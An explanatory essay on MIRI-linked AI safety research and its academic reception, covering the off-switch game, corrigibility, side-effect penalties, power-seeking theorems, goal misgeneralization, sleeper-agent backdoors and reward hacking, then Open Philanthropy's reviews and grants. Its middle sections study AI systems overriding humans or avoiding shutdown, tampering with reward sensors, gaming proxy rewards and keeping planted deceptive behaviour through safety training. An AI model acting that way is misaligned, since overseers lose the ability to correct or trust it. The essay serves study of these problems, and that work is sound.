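The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI ran the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI) at MIRI's offices in Berkeley from May 27 to June 17, 2016. At least 50 people took part, with about 15 there on a typical day, and the programme included 17 talks and weekend workshops. Most of MIRI's earlier workshops had been about logic or decision theory, but the colloquium spent a week each on making AI systems easier to inspect, making them fail safely, telling them what people want, and studying agents that affect one another. Jessica Taylor also presented a new MIRI agenda on how to direct a very capable system built with methods like those of current machine learning.

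Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning moved from a university to MIRI's circle. Stuart Russell, who had developed it at Berkeley with Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, included it in his opening talk at the colloquium. MIRI reported that this work and Hadfield-Menell's talk on corrigibility attracted a lot of interest, and that Jan Leike and Tom Everitt led investigations into the theory of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

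In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and works out what reward they are pursuing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two faults in this as a way of giving a robot the right goals. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt a person's reward as its own, and so want coffee itself when it should learn to bring them coffee. The second is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching, which is often a poor way to teach. The paper therefore describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

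In one example, a person makes two items by hand, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially treats every split of value between the two as equally likely. If she considered only the value of her own items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects her to teach it will make 50 of each, worth 50.

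MIRI's contact with Berkeley continued after the colloquium. Eleven people attended its first workshop on machine learning in August 2016, including Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan and Paul Christiano from Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna from Harvard. According to MIRI, the participants worked on penalties for side effects and a model of Goodhart's law, among other topics. Turner and Evan Hubinger both attended the weekend workshop for CHAI's and MIRI's interns in July 2018.

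### The off-switch game

Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the problem of corrigibility in a 2015 MIRI paper. They looked for an addition to an agent's utility function (its score for each outcome) that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

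*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) started from the same problem but assumed that the robot is trying to help a human without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative.

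Suppose U is equally likely to be 10 or −8.

| Robot's choice | If U is 10 | If U is −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The same holds for any probabilities. Waiting gives the larger of U and 0, which is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average therefore cannot be less than the average of either:

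E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. This is a version of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Here the information is the human's decision, which shows whether U is positive. If a random event such as a lightning strike triggered the switch instead, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices.

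The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), which grew out of a MIRIx workshop, extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It showed that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that U is positive, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the human decides correctly in each case.

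In the example above, if the human makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting until e reaches about 44%. But if the robot is 99% sure that U is 10, an error rate of 0.8% makes acting at once better. A confident robot will therefore override any human who isn't nearly perfect. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants makes poor choices, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can take.

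Hadfield-Menell did this work as a doctoral student on a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. He presented the main results at the colloquium on June 8, 2016, before his name appears on any MIRI workshop list, so as far as the lists show, he didn't get the problem from a workshop. He could have read MIRI's paper, which he cites, or heard about the problem from Russell, his co-author and an adviser to MIRI. The acknowledgements name CHAI and several other funders, but not MIRI.

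### When the robot's model is wrong

Ryan Carey, who worked at MIRI in late 2016, objected that the robot defers only if its model of human preferences is right. An off switch matters most when the robot's design is flawed, and in that case the model may be wrong too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI funded, gives an example of this with a single programming error.

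A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so that it scores the −50 outcome as 54. The faulty robot scores both results of the risky action above 1, so nothing the human does will change its choice. The fault and the −50 outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so her expected value is negative whatever she does.

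A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more reward from carrying on than from stopping. The human does better if the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the button. She can then order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a way around the button, the original problem returns. A large reward for shutting down would also give a working robot an incentive to shut down.

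Carey's objection limits what engineers can conclude from the off-switch game, but it doesn't refute the game's mathematics, which assumes that the robot has the correct probabilities. He argued that shutdown should depend on something much smaller that engineers can check, such as one verified part of the program, instead of on the robot's entire model of what people value.

Researchers at CHAI later found a problem that arises even with a correct model and a rational human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) considered cases in which the AI knows something the human doesn't. Suppose an AI has code to delete some files. The human knows which of two operating systems she has, and the AI knows which one the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

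| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 3 | −5 |
| Newer system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the human should agree only on the newer system, for an average gain of 1. The human does better if the AI asks only about newer code and runs older code without asking, which is worth 1 on average. The human then blocks newer code on the older system, and the average gain rises to 1.75. The best AI for the human therefore sometimes acts without asking. Giving the human more information can even make the AI defer less often.

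*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which also studies such games, returns to the difficulty in the office-supplies example. If everything a person would do for one goal also makes sense for another, a robot that assumes she is acting alone can never become certain which goal she has.

### From side effects to power

Krakovna did her best-known work on side effects at DeepMind, after the August 2016 workshop. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) cites MIRI's machine learning agenda as one source for the problem. Ramana Kumar, another former workshop participant, was a co-author.

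Suppose a robot earns a reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase is in the way. The robot will break the vase unless the reward function mentions vases. Designers can't list everything a robot might damage, and they can't forbid all irreversible changes, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the robot's effect on the world. With the right weight, the penalty exceeds the benefit of a shortcut through the vase but not the reward for making an omelette.

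The penalty needs a baseline, a state of the world with which to compare the actual one. Obvious baselines can produce strange behaviour.

| Baseline | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from the end of a belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to break |
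| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these faults |

The penalty also has to depend on how much damage the agent does. A measure based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over every possible state of the world. If there are ten states and an action puts four of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4 before weighting.

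In tests on small grids, this measure avoided the bad behaviour when combined with the third baseline, but the researchers did not consider the problem solved. A car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would receive no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

Turner built on the first version of their paper. His measure, attainable utility, penalises the agent for changing how well it could achieve a collection of arbitrary goals. It penalises gains as well as losses, so an agent has a reason not to acquire abilities that its task doesn't require. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, cites Carey's objection. It also cites a paper on low-impact AI by Armstrong and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who had both attended MIRI workshops.

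Researchers still use the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the arbitrary goals with more general scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. In Turner's version, the designer had to set it in advance.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

A penalty for gaining the ability to achieve many goals is close to a penalty for gaining power. Turner also studied whether agents tend to seek power without such a penalty. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay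 in the one it chooses has power 2/3.

Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent behaves optimally.
- The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so rewards along the way don't matter.
- One set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another. In other words, exchanging pairs of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into one in the larger.
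- The outcomes in these two sets have no states in common with any other outcome that could be best for some reward function.

The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned to different states. According to the theorem, at least as many of the possible reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being off has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the highest reward goes to a state the agent can reach only by staying on, so the best policy avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the assignments.

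"Most reward functions" therefore refers only to most reassignments of the same rewards, and designers don't choose among those at random. A designer who rewards an agent only for being off, for example, will get an agent that shuts down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but argue that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage dangerous power-seeking.

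Power is also not always worth having. Suppose one route leads to a choice of three final states, and a more direct route leads to only two of the three. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But if each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the direct route is better two-thirds of the time.

The authors warned that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they usually observe only part of their environment. The authors also did not know when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others. This last gap matters most for arguments about catastrophe, because an agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone. The philosopher David Thorstad examines how much such theorems contribute to those arguments in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

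Turner became more critical of the framework. In an interview with Filan for AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI. His next paper on the subject, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of optimality. It covers any decision process that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward function. If power makes many more outcomes available, most settings of the parameter will lead the process to seek power. On his website, TurnTrout, he recommends this paper over the earlier one and calls the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

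These results became part of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Turner was at Oregon State University, and his link to MIRI was mainly through Berkeley, where CHAI supported him, Andrew Critch and Rohin Shah in their work on the 2019 paper. But MIRI had worked on the question earlier, and the paper cites MIRI's article on corrigibility and a formal model of resource-seeking by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Hubinger, Krakovna, Filan and others commented on drafts.

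### Goals that training did not intend

Turner's thesis predicts power-seeking only to the extent that a trained system optimises the reward function used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is about systems that optimise a different objective. Its authors were Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Skalse and Scott Garrabrant.

Hubinger says he had the idea as a MIRI intern, and the 2018 summer program's writing day provides some further evidence. He, Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant all published posts that day, although none of their titles mentions learned optimization. The closest post in Pace's list is an anonymous one about when "misaligned subagents" can arise in classifiers. So people at the program were discussing related questions, but the list doesn't show when the five began their project.

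Training a machine learning system means adjusting it until it scores well. The trained system may itself search for ways to reach some goal. That goal only has to produce high scores during training, so it may differ from the one the designers intended. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) calls this a failure of inner alignment. It can occur even if the designers specify exactly the right reward.

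*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how a trained agent can keep its abilities but use them for the wrong goal. One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

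More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins throughout the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported another remedy. Its agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, but went for the coin in the new levels after continuing to learn there without reward.

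These experiments support only part of the 2019 argument. They show that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not that it searches for ways to achieve that goal, since a habit of running right would explain the same behaviour. The remedy in the second experiment also depends on the designer knowing which features of the training levels coincided. A designer can easily see this in a game with one coin, but may miss it in a more complicated task.

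The main concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) was a system that understands its training and behaves well only to avoid correction. Evan Hubinger, a co-author, later led a test of one part of this idea, "Sleeper Agents" (2024). The researchers trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This showed that deceptive behaviour can survive such training, but not that it would arise without anyone planting it. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests of how well AI models reason about themselves, cites both papers.

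### Faulty rewards at Canberra and Oxford

Everitt and Skalse focused their doctoral research on a different problem, flaws in the reward itself. Everitt, at the Australian National University, worked on "wireheading". An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to tamper with the sensor that produces it, as a student might alter a grade instead of studying. In his talk at the 2016 colloquium, he proposed that the agent treat the signal as evidence about what people value rather than maximise it. A further constraint, based on the agent's beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper without the designer having to list every forbidden action.

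Everitt had released the paper before he gave the talk, so he did not get the idea from the colloquium. The theory behind it came mainly from Marcus Hutter's group in Canberra. Leike's thesis lists Everitt's work on wireheading, self-modification and decision theory among the AI safety research that had grown out of general reinforcement learning, Hutter's field. But Everitt often worked with people who went to MIRI's events. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites papers he wrote with Leike, Filan and Krakovna. He has since published with Carey and van Merwijk on the value of information, the concept that explains why the robot waits in the off-switch game.

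At Oxford, Skalse studied when a simplified reward is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. In the paper, a proxy reward is "unhackable" if doing better on the proxy can never mean doing worse on the true reward. Co-author David Krueger had helped build test environments for AI safety at MIRI's 2016 colloquium.

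Rewarding only part of what one wants can give a worse policy a higher score. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the kitchen and the living room, each worth 1, but rewards it only for the living room. One policy cleans the living room 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen. Another cleans the living room 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy earns more reward, 0.6 to 0.5, although the second is much better when both rooms are counted, 1.5 to 0.6.

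Skalse and colleagues proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. If an agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation. Unless the two rewards weight situations in essentially the same way, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other.

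This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because Skalse's definition requires safety for every pair of policies, including pairs no one would use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls that definition canonical but particularly strict. It proves a weaker guarantee for its own method, comparing only the best policy under the repaired reward with a reference policy.

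Skalse's definition has entered the wider machine learning literature. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of agents exploiting their rewards or escaping the limits of their training environments, cites both his paper and Krakovna's work on the same problem. Many of these agents were optimising exactly the reward they were given, so the cases are better evidence for the problem Skalse studied at Oxford than for the inner misalignment he had written about with Hubinger.

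## How did academics judge this research?

Most of the academics who reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 found it competent but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews to help decide how much to give MIRI, and its own advisers doubted that the research would do much to make AI safer. The main exception was Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on a proof checker that can reason about itself. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately.

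### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what additional staff might contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer researchers.

The four technical advisers were Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both attended MIRI's 2013 workshops, and Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, machine learning researchers who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two advisers assessed each of the four written works, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The outside reviewers did not assess the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, assessed it. Dewey had also attended a 2013 workshop,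 and he spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, forecast the outside reviews before they began. He published his forecasts with his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Work | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning proof checker (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 10% | Impressive |
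| Inductive coherence, on probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | Clear, but not exciting |
| Forecasting when results arrive late | 8% | Adds little, and the proofs have gaps |
| Optimal predictors (Vanessa Kosoy's draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review |

Soares thought the proof checker paper was unlikely to do well because it left out the connection to AI, but it got the best review. The reviewer called it exceptionally well written but pointed out that the authors had not tried their method on a real program that updates itself.

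Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows why the other papers fared worse. One professor described the researchers who developed inductive coherence as smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities". Their algorithm takes doubly exponential time. If a calculation takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, for example, raising n from 3 to 5 increases the steps from 256 to about 4.3 billion. The professor also suspected that someone who stopped the algorithm early could not, in general, tell how close its current probability was to the final one.

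An adviser objected instead that the paper was about a reasoner's strength, not its safety. A system that misses a pattern may still be safe if it is appropriately uncertain. The paper's definition also allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards.

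The outside reviewers of the forecasting paper disagreed about how hard it would be to reproduce. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two more for a correct write-up.

Overall, Open Philanthropy judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would produce substantially more. This is a harsh comparison for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the five results were only a sample of MIRI's work.

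The advisers were also sceptical about the subject itself. They agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

### Why MIRI still got $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It settled on a single grant of $500,000, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016) dates to August 2016. Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year.

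Open Philanthropy gave the grant partly because it had doubts about the review. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It expected the grant to increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety, and hoped that MIRI's new machine learning research would turn out better. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

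Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI safety, for fear of being associated with MIRI. It was concerned, too, that MIRI had little contact with universities and, apart from Jessica Taylor, almost no practical experience of machine learning.

### MIRI's reply

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither inductive coherence nor the forecasting paper was compelling on its own. MIRI valued them mainly because the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. He had counted the two papers as one result and also listed Jan Leike's paper with Taylor and Fallenstein on the grain of truth problem. He gave that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, more than any of the others, but Open Philanthropy did not review it.

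Soares had expected no serious technical flaws. When a reviewer found gaps in the forecasting paper's main proof, Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

He had a better answer to the reviewer's suggestion that a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records, would work just as well. Suppose one coin toss determines every outcome in a run, nobody sees the outcomes until the run ends, and each run is much longer than all the earlier ones together. The right forecast is always 50%. But after a long run of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has the best record, so the standard method follows that forecaster into the next run, which is just as likely to be tails. The paper had used an example like this to show why a new method was needed.

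Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems. He wanted its researchers to work on problems that established methods fit badly, because universities were less likely to study them and the answers might be easy to find. Yudkowsky argued before the review that the most useful ideas would be simple enough for a reviewer to think "Oh I could have thought of that". If he was right, unimpressed reviewers are not evidence of success or failure. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made progress, but Open Philanthropy had found no compelling alternative way to judge the work.

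The main disagreement was about AI. Soares thought it would be very hard to make smarter-than-human systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason, and that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. He believed the advisers were less convinced of both points. Someone who rejects both has little reason to fund this research, even if the mathematics is good.

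### The larger grants

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The biggest change behind Open Philanthropy's major grant to MIRI was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with a strong reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes this explanation at length. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants for AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

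The funder remained sceptical after considering its advisers' views together, though it had become more confident that MIRI's research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. That is a sensible reason to make a risky grant, but a doctoral student usually needs several academics to value the work, including a supervisor and examiners.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years. It listed a summer fellows program and workshops for computer scientists among the planned uses. The three grants totaled about $6.9 million.

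Dewey thought philosophers had been less fair to MIRI than computer scientists had. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance, based on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. He blamed its lack of supporters in philosophy on social barriers and poor communication. He did not think these problems explained the reviews of the logic papers, because the reviewers had mostly described those papers accurately and had praised one of them.

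### What Steinhardt told MIRI

MIRI had known for years that outside researchers found its work too informal or unclear. In MIRI's review of 2013, Luke Muehlhauser gave the example of a conversation with Steinhardt on January 21, 2014. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript the next month.

Muehlhauser thought the main obstacle was "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener believes and the conclusion. He described AI researchers who had never thought about the question in detail but told him that advanced AI was 300 years away. According to the MIRI (2014) transcript, Steinhardt thought differences in culture and communication were probably a bigger problem. He found Yudkowsky's writing neither clear nor concise, and thought it was better suited to winning converts than to persuading sceptical academics.

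But Steinhardt also wanted MIRI to argue for its research differently and, to some extent, to work on different problems. He suggested starting from the damage that badly engineered software can do, a concern that doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. A researcher could then try to turn a desired property, such as "never do anything dangerous", into a precise specification that a computer can check. Steinhardt said program analysis specialists would welcome progress on this, and that people tend to work on problems where they can measure how well they are doing. He advised MIRI to show researchers the next core difficulty instead of telling them that the whole area was important.

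He did not expect decision theory to be relevant to AI safety at all, and clearer writing would not have answered that objection.

Some of the same people had already disagreed about what academics could do. In October 2013, Steinhardt and Amodei talked to MIRI along with Holden Karnofsky, who was then at the charity evaluator GiveWell and was Open Philanthropy's executive director by 2016. In MIRI's published summary (2014), Steinhardt and Amodei argue that academics need only a plain English description of a problem, because they are trained to formalise problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought few people could do this. He expected that MIRI would have to solve 50% or even 80% of a problem before it could hand the rest to others.

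These early disagreements make the 2016 review somewhat less independent than it looks. Two of the four advisers and one of the three people who made the grant decision had argued with MIRI about its approach before any of the five results existed. The outside professors' reviews are better evidence of how academics would have received a doctoral student's work on these problems.

### Could a student build a thesis on it?

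Muehlhauser had claimed that academics could treat MIRI's problems as ordinary questions in their own fields, but that those who did tended to miss what mattered for AI safety. Doctoral study is a test of both claims, because a student needs a supervisor, somewhere to publish, and a field that future employers recognise.

His first claim is right about supervisors for some topics. Hannes Leitgeb could supervise Catrin Campbell-Moore, and Marcus Hutter could supervise Leike, because both supervisors already worked on closely related questions. Muehlhauser had noticed other overlaps, such as existing research on "adjustable autonomy", which concerns how much freedom to give a machine. But a student who wanted to build self-reasoning proof checkers would have had few choices of supervisor. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper thought universities worldwide could train only a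 few doctoral students a year with the right mix of logic and programming skills, and mostly used those places for more fashionable subjects.

Papers that grew out of MIRI's problems appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and the proceedings of respected computer science conferences. Papers in MIRI's own style were harder to publish. Soares expected reviews of its work on inductive coherence to resemble some MIRI had received from IJCAI, a leading AI conference. He thought most reviewers would accept the mathematics but not see what problem it solved or whether it had been difficult.

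The two claims are most in tension over the need for a recognisable field. A reviewer of the forecasting paper recommended using the standard framework for learning from delayed results. Soares replied that most of the usual simplifications would break the link to the problem MIRI cared about, which was predicting the results of computations too long to run. A student who followed the reviewer's advice would probably have written a paper that was easier to publish but less useful to MIRI.

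Even so, the evidence for Muehlhauser's second claim is weak. He based it partly on the 2013 workshops, where the people most focused on Friendly AI included Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein. They already knew the problems well, so experience may explain their success just as well as motivation does. MIRI also decided what counted as progress, and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problems MIRI favoured mattered much for safety.

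Dylan Hadfield-Menell's "The Off-Switch Game" shows that a student can satisfy a university by using standard game theory and still stay focused on safety. Muehlhauser was comparing people's reasons for working on a problem, not the language they used, so his claim allows for this. The risk of losing that focus is greater for someone who likes the mathematics but has no particular interest in AI.

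### An ordinary academic field?

Researchers in agent foundations still disagree about whether the field should keep its unusual form or become more like a normal academic subject. One of them raised this question in an online dialogue where three researchers discussed how to strengthen the field.

The main argument for change was that many established academics have relevant skills but know little about alignment. One proposal was to reverse the usual training program by sending junior alignment researchers to assist senior academics in fields such as information theory. The assistants could warn these academics about well-known traps, such as assuming that a trained system's goal must match the signal used to train it. A practical obstacle was that academics had no good introduction they could use to justify such a project.

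Much of the discussion repeated points from 2014. One participant argued that academics need to see a problem as tractable, interesting and suited to their own methods; Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser much the same. Another had met people who were absorbed in puzzles about agency but could not connect them to AI risk, a problem that had worried Muehlhauser.

One participant also argued for leaving small groups alone, because scientific progress often comes from a few people who build up specialised knowledge over many years and whose work makes little sense to outsiders until it is nearly finished. The participant admitted that many who claim such expertise are wrong or even frauds. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell a promising group from a failing one, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016.

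The field has since begun to hold academic conferences. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hosted a five-day conference on agent foundations in March 2025, which was planned for 30 to 40 people, free to attend and open to paper submissions. Iliad, an organisation that runs conferences on the mathematics of alignment, scheduled another there for March 2–6, 2026, with about 35 places, and called it the third in the series. David Udell, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Matthias Dellago and a pseudonymous colleague posted Iliad's announcement. None of the three named organisers attended MIRI's 2013 workshops.

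The announcements for the two conferences do not list speakers or attendees, so it is unclear whether any former MIRI participants came. MIRI's influence is easier to see in the topics, which included embedded agency and updateless decision theory in 2025, and logical induction in 2026 alongside more conventional subjects such as causality and learning theory.

Iliad also held a larger conference, ODYSSEY, in 2025. It drew more than 100 people and has published proceedings, according to Iliad's description as reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Students can therefore present this work to people who understand it, but hiring committees will probably still give a paper in such new proceedings less weight than one in an established journal.

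## Did the programs create academic careers or draw people out of universities?

Between 2014 and 2017, at least nine people who had attended a MIRI event joined its research staff. Only one, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, clearly broke off a university career to do so. Four came from companies, and two were due to finish their doctorates before joining. There is also no good evidence that a MIRI event got anyone a university post. There is better evidence that the programs had smaller effects, by bringing forward decisions people were already close to making and by introducing future co-authors to each other.

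### What would count as evidence

If someone attended a MIRI workshop and later became a professor, the workshop may have changed that person's skills or plans, or MIRI may have picked someone who would have become a professor anyway. The workshop may also have helped by introducing the person to a future co-author, referee or employer, rather than through its teaching.

MIRI could have tested these explanations by choosing at random among equally promising applicants, but it chose on merit. With random selection, any large, lasting difference between those who were admitted and those who were not would have come from the program, and tracing who later worked with whom would have shown how much of it came from contacts. The closest substitute would be a comparison with the 37 promising applicants who had not attended a workshop by the end of 2013, but MIRI's review of that year gives only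 their number.

Even a full list of names might not settle the question. The 23 promising applicants who attended probably included Will Sawin, Jeremy Hahn and Catrin Campbell-Moore, who later got their first faculty posts. Those three are 13% of the 23. Suppose that two of the 37 who did not attend, or 5%, also got faculty posts. The gap looks large, but if five of the 60 were always going to become faculty members and the workshops made no difference, at least three of the five would be among the attendees 28% of the time by chance.

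The remaining evidence is what participants say they would have done without the programs. Scott Garrabrant says the summer fellows program mainly led him to join MIRI sooner, though without it he might have done a postdoc in combinatorics.

Jessica Taylor had already ruled out a doctorate when she chose MIRI over a job at Google. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that she had the Google offer when she finished her master's degree at Stanford. She had considered a doctorate there or at Berkeley, but thought research in industry gave her a better chance to work on important problems.

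Nate Soares was also working at Google when MIRI's course list helped him get into the December 2013 workshop, and MIRI announced three months later that it had hired him. His path from MIRI's programs to a new career is the easiest to trace of any participant's, and he moved from one non-university job to another.

These accounts are limited because people wrote them years after their decisions, knowing how things had turned out. People who stayed close to AI safety also had more reason to write about their decisions than those who attended a workshop and then went back to a field such as topology.

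### Whom MIRI hired

The table lists the nine participants in the order they joined.

| Researcher | Joined MIRI | Came from | University status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | March 2014 | Bristol, on MIRI's lists | Bachelor's degree; role at Bristol unknown |
| Nate Soares | Announced March 2014 | Google | None |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Quixey, a software company | Had a doctorate; left Wisconsin in 2013 |
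| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Stanford | Had just finished a master's degree |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | Jane Street, a trading firm | Had a doctorate; had deferred a research post |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | UCLA | Had just finished a doctorate |
| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | Google | Bachelor's degree |
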